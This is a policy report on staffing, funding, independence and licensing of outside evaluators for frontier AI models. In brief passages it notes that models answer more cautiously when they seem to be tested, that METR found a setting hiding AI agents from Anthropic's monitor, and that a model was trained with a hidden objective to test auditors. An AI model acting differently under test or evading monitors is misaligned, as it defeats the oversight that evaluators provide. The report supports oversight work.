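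Automated tests can also require a lot of computing. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) describes a briefing in which the UK institute advised readers to consider the computing budget behind any estimate of a model's cyber risk. Tests run with little computing can underestimate what a model can do, and "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A regulator that cut both staff and computing could get many reassuring results that were poor evidence of safety.

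Another limit is that models respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, while newer ones did not. An automated test that repeats one recognisable format thousands of times might therefore measure how a model behaves for testers. Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it does not appear to be under test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reviewing random samples of AI interactions doesn't let evaluators anticipate new problems. Automated tests and sampling find different things, so evaluators should use both.

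Automation is best for repeating known tests on each new version of a model. This would free specialists for exploratory work such as METR's attack on Anthropic's monitor.

### Building capacity, buying it or making companies pay

A government that builds its own team gets people who can handle secrets, remember earlier cases and give evidence for the state. It can also assign them to any developer without negotiating a contract first. But recruiting them takes years, and a new administration may neglect them. CAISI has had three heads this year, including an acting one.

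Buying expertise is faster than building it in-house. The EU can appoint outside experts for a particular evaluation, and American agencies already commission tests from companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported in October that Scale AI, best known for supplying training data to AI developers, had published a benchmark called DualChem to help agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry. But an agency needs its own chemists and statisticians to decide whether such a benchmark is any good. The best evaluators may also already work for the company the agency wants to investigate.

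Illinois has chosen to make companies pay for their own audits. This costs taxpayers little, and the budget grows as more developers come under the law. It also gives private firms a reason to train auditors, because they can count on business every year. But the law doesn't itself train any auditors, and developers would choose and pay the people who judge them. The state also needs someone who can understand the redacted report it receives. If neither the Attorney General's office nor the emergency management agency has anyone who can tell a weak biological-weapons test from a strong one, the state will have trouble recognizing a poor audit.

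Public capacity should therefore come first, though this is a judgement about priorities and not a calculation. It can be small. A core of perhaps 20 to 40 specialists could set the questions, repeat a sample of tests and read the audits critically, while company-funded auditors checked records and controls. The government could hire outside experts in rarer fields, such as virology, when a case needed them. At $300,000 each, 30 specialists would cost $9 million a year, slightly less than CAISSI's present budget.

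A levy on developers could pay for that core without letting any company choose its evaluator. Public funding alone doesn't guarantee independence from the industry. For example, the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, part of the October announcement, will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Sharing the work between countries

Developers sell largely the same models everywhere, so each country can use much of what the others learn about them. If the US, the UK and the EU each staffed the illustrative programme alone, they would need a total of 324 evaluators to examine the same six companies. If each took one subject and shared its findings, each would need 36. The UK institute could staff that, but it would take up nearly all of the EU's AI safety unit. Smaller countries, which could never staff such a programme, would benefit even more. Developers would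 also have fewer teams to host and fewer copies of sensitive models to protect.

Christoph suggests that regulators elsewhere could build on the EU's work if its enforcement produces useful information in a form they can reuse. The International Network, whose members include the EU, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea, is developing common methods and documentation for this purpose.

But if countries share all their testing, an error in it affects all of them. In the Network's first joint exercise, Singapore's low score on a mathematics test exposed a software problem only because two other institutes had run the same test. A country that relies entirely on a foreign institute is also vulnerable to political changes that affect it. Any government that had planned to use CAISSI's published reports would have lost its source this year, and the benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 are classified.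 A finding that satisfies an American agency may also not be what the EU's AI Act requires. Tests in English may miss failures in other languages.

A reasonable compromise is to divide the expensive first round of testing and have a second country repeat part of it. If three partners did this, and each added six people to repeat selected tests from the other two, each would need 42 evaluators instead of 108. The partners would have to exchange full logs and model versions as well as scores, so that the second team could find the cause of any disagreement. Each country should also remain able to run urgent tests alone, since its partners may be unwilling or not allowed to share their results when it needs them.

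## Keeping evaluators independent of the companies they assess

Skilled evaluators with good access can still produce misleading findings, even without bribery or dishonesty, if the company they assess has power over them. The company may choose them, pay them, decide whether they can come back, and later offer them jobs.

### How companies influence evaluators

Honest auditors can disagree about whether a developer "substantially complied" with its framework, because the Illinois law doesn't define the phrase. Suppose two out of three auditors think it did. If the developer talks to all three before hiring one, it will pick one of those two, and the public will read a sincere opinion that the developer knew in advance. The report will look normal. The signs of this kind of selection are a contract that the developer awarded without outside approval, no record of the other auditors it approached,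 or a change of auditor soon after a critical report.

Payment gives an evaluator a reason to keep its client happy, especially if that client provides much of its income. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. Warning signs in a contract are extra work for the same client, a fee that depends on the result, and a fee too low to cover the promised tests. A single report rarely shows the effect of payment, but results across many reports may cluster just inside the legal limit.

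For evaluators of frontier models, independence may depend more on access than on money. A non-profit can replace a client's fee with a grant, but only the developer can let it examine an unreleased model. If the developer can decline to renew an access agreement without giving a reason, the evaluator has a motive to soften its report. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that independence depends on these arrangements as well as on the evaluator. It recommends written, multi-year terms that cover how long access lasts and how it is renewed. If a report omits these details, readers can't judge how free the evaluator was in writing it.

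Evaluators may also hope to work for the developer later, or may have worked there before and still own shares they can't yet sell. Signs of these conflicts are a contract that lets the company hire the evaluator's staff without a waiting period, and a disclosure statement that covers only current jobs.

The small size of the field makes these problems worse. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from developers they helped to evaluate. An evaluator that offends one developer therefore loses a large share of its possible work.

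Still, evaluators do sometimes contradict the companies they depend on. METR relied on Anthropic for access when it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. One case can't show how often evaluators hold back, and nobody has a true answer to compare their reports with. Holding back is easier to detect in pollution audits, where a second team can measure the same chimney.

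### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants had been required to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

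The system already had safeguards that would seem credible in an AI law. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, and a proper audit cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

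The experiment covered 473 plants. In a randomly chosen half, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool at a fixed rate of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced *back-checks*, measuring the same pollutants at the same places for a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
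4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half got $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Near the end, the researchers had the colleges check a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

Many of the audit results under the old system were false. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the back-checks found 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

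The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution under the new one. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors.

Plants also polluted less once their auditors reported more truthfully. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because of less water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

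Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus. Two years may also be too short for back-checkers and auditors to start colluding. The reforms did not change the share of plants that filed no audit in a given year, which was about 30% in both groups. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

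### What carries over to frontier AI

Central payment at a fixed rate carries over most easily. It needs only a fund and a realistic estimate of what an audit costs.

Random assignment is harder to apply to frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year, all certified for the same standard measurements. Frontier AI has only a few evaluators, with different specialities, so a random draw could send virologists to examine a cyberattack test. Evaluators would also need vetting and time to learn the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors must first invest in understanding a client. A sensible version for AI would be to choose randomly among the evaluators qualified in each subject and assign them for two or three years.

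Back-checks work if the developer has preserved the model version and the evaluator has kept full logs, but applying Gujarat's 20% rate to whole audits would be a mistake. An auditor in Gujarat who falsified ten readings had about an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8^10). A frontier auditor might carry out two audits a year, so if the regulator re-examined a random fifth of all audits, the chance of checking at least one of the two would be only 36%. It would be better for a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests in every audit.

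Gujarat's accuracy bonus should not be used for AI evaluators. It rewarded agreement with a second measurement of the same thing, but two AI evaluators can disagree because one was better at elicitation, and the bonus would penalise the better one. A second team following a standard procedure would probably not have found the setting that hid AI agents from Anthropic's monitor, so METR could have lost its bonus because of the most useful finding of its visit.

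The fall in emissions may not carry over either, because it depended on a regulator known for cutting off electricity and water. There is no evidence that frontier evaluators invent results, as Gujarat's auditors did. If dependence affects their work, it probably does so through subtler decisions, such as which tests to run and how strongly to word a conclusion.

### AEF-1 and the Forum's letter

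The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to define independence for the field in its standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a version dated 4 December 2025. The citation lists people from Transluce, METR and SecureBio among the standard's authors, so evaluators wrote much of the standard they are meant to follow.

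AEF-1 ends with a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. One condition is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Another is that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. Specific items cover, for example, shareholdings and whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

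On 18 September 2026, the Forum published an open letter on evaluators who work inside developers. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Its five conditions are:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. Frontier developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and pay them nothing that depends on their findings.
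2. Each developer hosts several evaluators with different expertise, who may make their disagreements public.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are limited in time and in purpose.
4. Developers may not retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, and its funding is secure even if it reaches one.
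5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

The letter goes further than AEF-1 on control. AEF-1's condition applies to the developer under evaluation, whereas the letter rules out ownership by any frontier developer. But the letter only makes requests, and a developer that ignores them faces no penalty.

### Gaps in the standard

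The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks these rules make evaluators look more independent than they are. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, then starts an evaluation organisation with money from a charity run by their father, who has invested in the company. The company offers the evaluator a job during the assessment. Bak-Coleman says no specific item in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

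The wording of AEF-1 supports Bak-Coleman on employment. Its checklist question is whether staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a competitor, so someone who left last month can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually cover a longer period. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for example, counts interests from the previous 48 months. He found a former OpenAI employee credited on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and a former OpenAI consultant who co-wrote a Transluce report on an OpenAI model.

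However, AEF-1's general condition on "potential conflicts of interest" is broad enough to include a recent job or a pending offer, and one of Bak-Coleman's own examples shows an evaluator going beyond the checklist. During METR's October assessment of Anthropic, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment, but it reported the job talks in the disclosures section of its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. A less conscientious evaluator could have left the talks out and still completed the checklist truthfully.

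He complains that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The specific clauses he quotes cover the evaluator's staff and owners but not its donors. An evaluator could decide that a donor's shares are a potential conflict and disclose them under the general condition, but it could also decide that they aren't. Adding a specific question about major donors would take almost no effort.

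Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop developers from using future access to influence evaluators. This is true of any standard that binds only evaluators, because the developer decides whom to invite back. In its letter, the Forum asks for protection from retaliation and for secure funding, which partly addresses the problem. But the letter doesn't explicitly cover a company letting an agreement expire, which is the easiest form of retaliation and the hardest to prove.

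AEF-1 requires disclosure of a competitor's stake in an evaluator but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling one. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. When American cardiologists draft clinical guidelines, a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. An evaluator with a recent tie to a developer could similarly help with the technical work and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

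### Donors, staff and effective altruism

METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers, according to the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). That rules out the most direct financial pressure, but critics also worry about indirect links. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related argument about employees who became rich at AI companies and now donate to organisations that oversee those companies.

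These links establish a possible motive, but they don't show that any donor has changed a finding. A donor to AI safety work may well want critical reports, and influence through a charity is weaker than a client's power to withhold its next fee. But Bak-Coleman's point is partly about public trust, and METR's own policy supports him on that. Its test is whether full publication of a conflict would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". Readers can apply that test only if they know who the donors are and what they own.

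The dispute became political in September 2026. Curi reports that critics have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for close ties to the companies they would oversee and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its members see advanced AI as a grave danger. Some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing groups too close to the leading developers.

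In one example, a lead outside investigator of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

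The two accusations imply opposite biases, since loyalty to a company would make an evaluator too lenient, while a strong belief in AI danger might make it too harsh. Either bias would do the most damage in a judgement that outsiders can't test, such as "catastrophic risk is low". The Forum's call for several evaluators with differing viewpoints is a good response, provided some of them come from outside the usual network.

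Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* suggests separating testing from advocacy. Evaluation companies would become more strictly for-profit and less mission-driven, and governments or civil society groups would hire them. This could make their work harder to dismiss as activism. But a for-profit evaluator depends more on fees, so the proposal helps only if developers aren't the main customers.

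### Comparing the remedies

Illinois law bars an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer it audits. The ban can't cover the audit fee, because the same law requires the developer to hire the auditor.

Rotation replaces the evaluator after a fixed period, which can reduce familiarity and the risk of capture, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Rotation alone was not enough in Gujarat, where auditors falsified readings despite a three-year limit. A plant that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one.

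A levy on leading AI companies would finance a common fund to pay evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year on 2025 figures. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select the evaluators. Six companies would contribute at least $60 million, nearly twice the $32.4 million cost of the illustrative team of 108 evaluators.

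The most complete proposal is a federal clearinghouse, which Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh describe in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). It would accredit auditors, finance them through fees from companies that opt in, and assign them to audits. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under public oversight because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

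| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial interests | Shares and side business that tie the auditor to the developer's success | Little money, but it may exclude former employees who can't yet sell their shares | The auditor still wants next year's fee, or a job |
| Rotation | Familiarity, and the hope of endless renewal | Each new team has to learn the company's systems | The company picks another lenient evaluator, or a few firms swap clients |
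| Random assignment | Shopping for a favourable opinion | Vetting, and a poorer match between skills and company | There are too few qualified evaluators for a real draw |
| Levy | The link between pleasing a client and getting paid | $10–50 million per company at the proposed rate | Companies gain influence over the fund, or stop contributing |
| Clearinghouse | Both selection and payment | A new federal body, plus company fees | The companies with most to hide don't opt in, or politicians put pressure on the body |

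Independent payment and independent assignment of auditors work best together, as in Gujarat. If a levy pays for audits but companies still choose the auditor, auditors can win business by being lenient. Companies that negotiate the fee can underpay a thorough auditor even if a neutral body assigned it. The clearinghouse would solve both problems, but only for companies that volunteer. A state could fix that by accepting mandatory audits only from auditors the clearinghouse had assigned. The clearinghouse would also need protection from political interference, because the weakening of agencies that worries Garcia and Siegel Singh could affect it too if it were federal.

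None of the five remedies guarantees future access or deals with later employment. Evaluators need a legal right to access, or at least a multi-year agreement that the company cannot end because it dislikes a finding. Those who lead an assessment would have to wait perhaps a year before working for the company they assessed, and everyone else would disclose all jobs and offers from the previous four years. A longer waiting period would discourage too many of the few people who can do the work.

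### When an independent audit protects the company

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law as an example of a rule apparently too narrow to change what employers did.

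Greater auditor independence could make a weak audit more misleading. A report finding that a developer complied with an undemanding safety framework is weak evidence of safety, whoever writes it, but customers, journalists and perhaps a court will find it more persuasive if the developer did not choose the auditor. So whoever assigns the auditor should also set the minimum scope of the audit, and the first page of the report should state which risks the auditor did not examine.

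## Licensing evaluators and checking their competence

Before a fund can pay auditors, or a body can assign them at random, someone has to draw up a list of auditors who can do the work. This was fairly easy in Gujarat because every audit firm took the same standard measurements, but there is no equivalent test yet for people who say they can audit a frontier developer.

Suppose eight people leave government laboratories and AI companies to start a firm called Ferncliff. They are very good at testing whether filters block requests for help with biological weapons, but they have little experience examining company records. Official recognition of their work could take several forms with easily confused names.

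*Registration* puts Ferncliff's name on a public list. The registrar checks that the form is complete and may later remove Ferncliff for misconduct, but does not examine its work.

*Accreditation* is formal recognition by an authorised body that Ferncliff is competent to do a defined kind of work. Assessors visit the firm, watch it carry out tests and check its methods against a published standard. For testing laboratories this is usually the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, which requires them to show that their methods are valid for their purpose and to monitor the quality of their results. Accreditation covers only the tests on an agreed list, so Ferncliff might be accredited for filter tests without being accredited to judge a developer's internal controls. The standard for inspection bodies is ISO/IEC 17020, and the standard for bodies that certify products is ISO/IEC 17065. The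 Illinois audit mixes testing, inspection and a formal opinion on compliance, so none of these standards fits it exactly.

Through *designation*, the government appoints Ferncliff to a public role, such as assessing products that cannot be sold without an outside check. The government may require accreditation first, or make its own assessment of Ferncliff.

*Certification* applies to the product or company that Ferncliff assesses. For example, a developer can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 for having an orderly system for managing AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. A certified developer can still have a dangerous model. If it advertises that "a registered auditor" checked the model, customers learn only that the auditor is on a list.

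### California's registry

California's AB 1405 creates a new registry for AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Ferncliff would have to register before auditing a developer's compliance with SB 53. It probably would not have to register just to measure how often a filter fails, because that tests the product rather than the company's controls.

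To register, Ferncliff would pay a fee and submit its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must list the standards Ferncliff applies and give the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The agency publishes this information with a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

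The duties after registration are more demanding. Ferncliff's audit reports must describe what it could not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access, which would make a thin audit easier to recognise. It must keep the supporting documents for ten years. It may not audit its own work, or assign anyone who, as the client's employee in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the subject of the audit. Its staff may not negotiate for a job with the client while working on the audit. One METR evaluator did negotiate for a job with Anthropic during the October assessment of the company. Staff may accept a job with the client the day after the audit ends, but an earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months.

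The rules address competence in one clause, which requires Ferncliff to ensure that the people on an audit collectively have the knowledge and skills to perform it. In practice, the auditor judges its own ability. The agency can investigate if someone reports a violation, and can remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

Licensed accountants have a separate route. If they follow their profession's own rules, they count as meeting the law's requirements on independence and competence, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. That makes sense for audits of sign-offs and record-keeping, but the board would be an odd choice to decide whether an accounting firm had misjudged a biological-weapons test.

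### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 creates the higher status of independent verification organisation (IVO). According to the enacted text, reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy in *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit evidence of its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge clients reasonable market rates if the payment does not depend on the result.

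The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. It must consider failures to follow standards, false statements in applications or reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on an organisation's integrity or competence. Including cybersecurity makes sense because an IVO may hold a developer's secrets. Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding or governance, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation.

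Companies do not have to hire an IVO, but the law gives them some reason to. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard "identified" under the law is relevant evidence, although it does not decide the case.

Until late August the bill was much more ambitious. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version with a seven-member state commission that would have published two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems well above it. The legislature removed the commission and its power to write standards. The agency must still convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts, to help identify standards. But California will now choose auditors without necessarily setting a level of safety for them to audit against, so if Ferncliff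 became an IVO, it would largely use its own standards.

Nine days after signing both bills, Governor Newsom moved up deadlines in each. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and to open the registry by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. The ban on unregistered audits, which the order doesn't mention, still takes effect in January 2029, so auditors will be able to register for 13 months before they have to. The earlier date for IVOs may matter more, because an Illinois developer looking for its first auditor in 2028 could choose one that California has already examined.

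These voluntary designations could soon matter more. The order also asked the agency to study whether to require large frontier developers to host IVOs on site and have them verify the developers' safety reports. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has since proposed mandatory safety evaluations (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Newsom plans a further order to help agencies prepare for new AI bills, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he wants independent verification in law. The criteria due in May 2027 may therefore determine who gets compulsory work later, and the agency should write them with that in mind.

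### The objection that California is fragmenting standards

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, opposed SB 813 in a letter to McNerney the day after the final amendments. It argued that California was creating a class of official auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit. A state designation might favour particular methods too early, and might differ from international standards. The Alliance would prefer California to rely on existing accreditation and on bodies such as the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, which has published more than 20 standards. (Its members include OpenAI, which nevertheless supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).)

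A firm like Ferncliff might need a Californian designation, a favourable assessment from the EU's AI Office and, if Congress acts, a federal licence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a federal discussion draft that would have a federal centre license IVOs and require large frontier developers to hire one twice a year. Three separate sets of paperwork would be a heavier burden for a firm of eight scientists than for a large accounting firm.

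SB 813 reduces this risk a little by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and to accept equivalent reports "to the extent practicable". The risk of divergence is also smaller than the Alliance suggests, because general standards for managing AI risk don't specify how hard an evaluator should try to get past a biological-weapons filter. International agreement on that could take years, and Illinois's audits begin in 2028 regardless.

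The Alliance is more persuasive on competence. It points out that SB 813 does not require applicants to have minimum experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation, or independent validation of their methods, and that the law doesn't explain who "identifies" the standards that courts may consider. California could fix both problems through the agency's criteria. But it should be careful about requiring experience or a record of comparable work, because hardly anyone has a long record of auditing frontier developers. A strict experience requirement would mostly limit the market to the few organisations that developers have already given access.

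Industry groups had also argued against AB 1405 by citing the shortage of good auditors. The committee quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and others called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked settled procedures and enough resources. The committee concluded instead that audit requirements kept failing in California because nobody had decided who could carry them out. This is plausible, since an early version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

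### Notified bodies in the EU

The EU's approach to high-risk AI systems comes from its product-safety law. A *notified body* is an organisation that a member state designates to assess products before sale. Most high-risk AI systems don't need an assessment by a notified body.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, suppliers of systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other sensitive uses check their own quality management and technical documents against the Act, then declare that the system conforms. So a hiring tool that needs a yearly outside audit in New York City can be sold in the EU without any outside assessment. For AI in a product that already has safety rules, such as a medical device, the supplier follows the procedure in those rules, which often involves a notified body.

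Biometric systems, such as face recognition, fall in between. The supplier can assess its own system if it has fully applied *harmonised standards*, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. A system that meets them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. If the standards don't exist, or the supplier has followed only part of them, it must use a notified body (or, for some police and migration uses, a public authority acting as one). Late standards therefore create extra work for notified bodies, which will also have trouble assessing systems without standards.

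In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management. It would help a notified body judge how a supplier organises its work, but not decide how accurate a face-recognition system has to be.

To become a notified body, Ferncliff would apply to the notifying authority in the EU country where it was established. It would have to show that it was competent, independent of the suppliers it assessed, and insured. The authority would then notify the Commission and the other member states, which would have two weeks to object if Ferncliff had an accreditation certificate. Without one, they would have two months, because they would need to examine other evidence of its competence. Member states were supposed to set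 up these authorities by August 2025, but many missed the deadline, so would-be notified bodies in those countries had nowhere to apply.

### The shortage of notified bodies for medical devices

The EU has already had one serious shortage of notified bodies. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 tightened the rules for devices and for the bodies that assess them, so existing notified bodies had to apply for designation again. The first succeeded in January 2019, 20 months after the regulation came into force.

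At the start of 2022, manufacturers held 22,793 valid certificates under the old rules, and 17,095 of these were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new rules, but notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates, about one for every four applications. The bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, less than a third of the old total, although new certificates don't replace old ones exactly one for one.

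In January 2023, when there were 36 designated bodies, the Commission proposed a delay to stop useful devices from disappearing from hospitals. The EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. Late applications from many manufacturers also contributed to the delay. Still, the stricter safety rules could not fully replace the old ones until there were enough people to apply them.

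The AI Act needs fewer outside assessments because it relies heavily on self-assessment. But many of the same overstretched bodies will assess AI in medical devices, and they will have to show that they understand AI as well. A legislature that wants outside assessment should open applications for assessors well before assessment becomes mandatory, and publish how many assessments the approved bodies can complete in a year. The number of bodies alone is a poor measure of capacity, since Ferncliff and a firm with 2,000 inspectors would each count as one.

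### Scoring evaluators of general-purpose models

Notified bodies have no role in the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of models with systemic risk are expected to involve outside evaluators, and the AI Office wants a way to judge whether those evaluators are suitable.

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes plans for a system that scores evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the subject, such as biology or cybersecurity, have the skills to test models for systemic risk, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Commission's AI Office presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, attended by experts from 19 organisations. The participants were broadly positive but asked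 for clarifications and suggested changes to how the office would score financial and managerial independence. The office says its views may change as the field develops.

Unlike a licence, a score can show that Ferncliff is excellent on biology and weak on company records, but only if the office keeps the parts separate. If it added them together, high marks for expertise could hide an evaluator's dependence on one developer for most of its income. Evaluators should have to meet a minimum score for independence, however expert they are. The office also chose participants for their experience in evaluating models, so it heard mainly from people whom the system might later score. They know the work best, but they may prefer criteria they already meet.

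### Planting faults to measure competence

California's application and a list of qualifications are both indirect evidence of competence. Gujarat's auditors were formally qualified, but many of their readings were false. A regulator can test competence more directly by giving an evaluator material with known faults and counting how many it finds.

To test candidates on auditing records, the regulator could build a realistic set of company files and alter some of them. In one, an executive's approval might be dated after the model's release. In another, a summary might report four successful attacks on a filter when the log shows 40. To test candidates on evaluating models, the regulator could train a small model to misbehave only in certain circumstances. In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong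 with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had neither the model's weights nor its training data, did not. Because this kind of test measures an evaluator's access as well as its skill, every candidate should get the same access.

Suppose Ferncliff finds 8 of 10 planted faults. Its estimated detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%, so an evaluator with this result could miss more than half of all faults or almost none.

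A larger test makes it possible to tell a good evaluator, which finds 90% of faults, from a mediocre one, which finds 70%.

| Planted faults | 95% interval if the evaluator finds 80% | Pass mark | Chance that the mediocre evaluator passes | Chance that the good evaluator passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% to 97% | 8 | 38% | 93% |
| 50 | 66% to 90% | 41 | 4% | 98% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 78 | 5% | Over 99% |

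Raising the pass mark would not make the ten-fault test reliable. If the regulator required evaluators to find all ten faults, the mediocre evaluator would pass only 3% of the time, but the good one would fail 65% of the time. About 50 faults are enough to distinguish the two, provided the faults are of different kinds, because a test made up of 50 altered dates would mostly measure whether the evaluator checks dates.

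The regulator also has to count false alarms, since an evaluator could find every fault by marking every file as suspicious. If Ferncliff flagged 60 files to find its eight faults, 52 of those flags would be wrong, and a developer would have good reason to complain. Missing a disabled monitor is also less forgivable than missing a late signature, so the regulator could require candidates to find all of a few critical faults as well as reach the overall pass mark.

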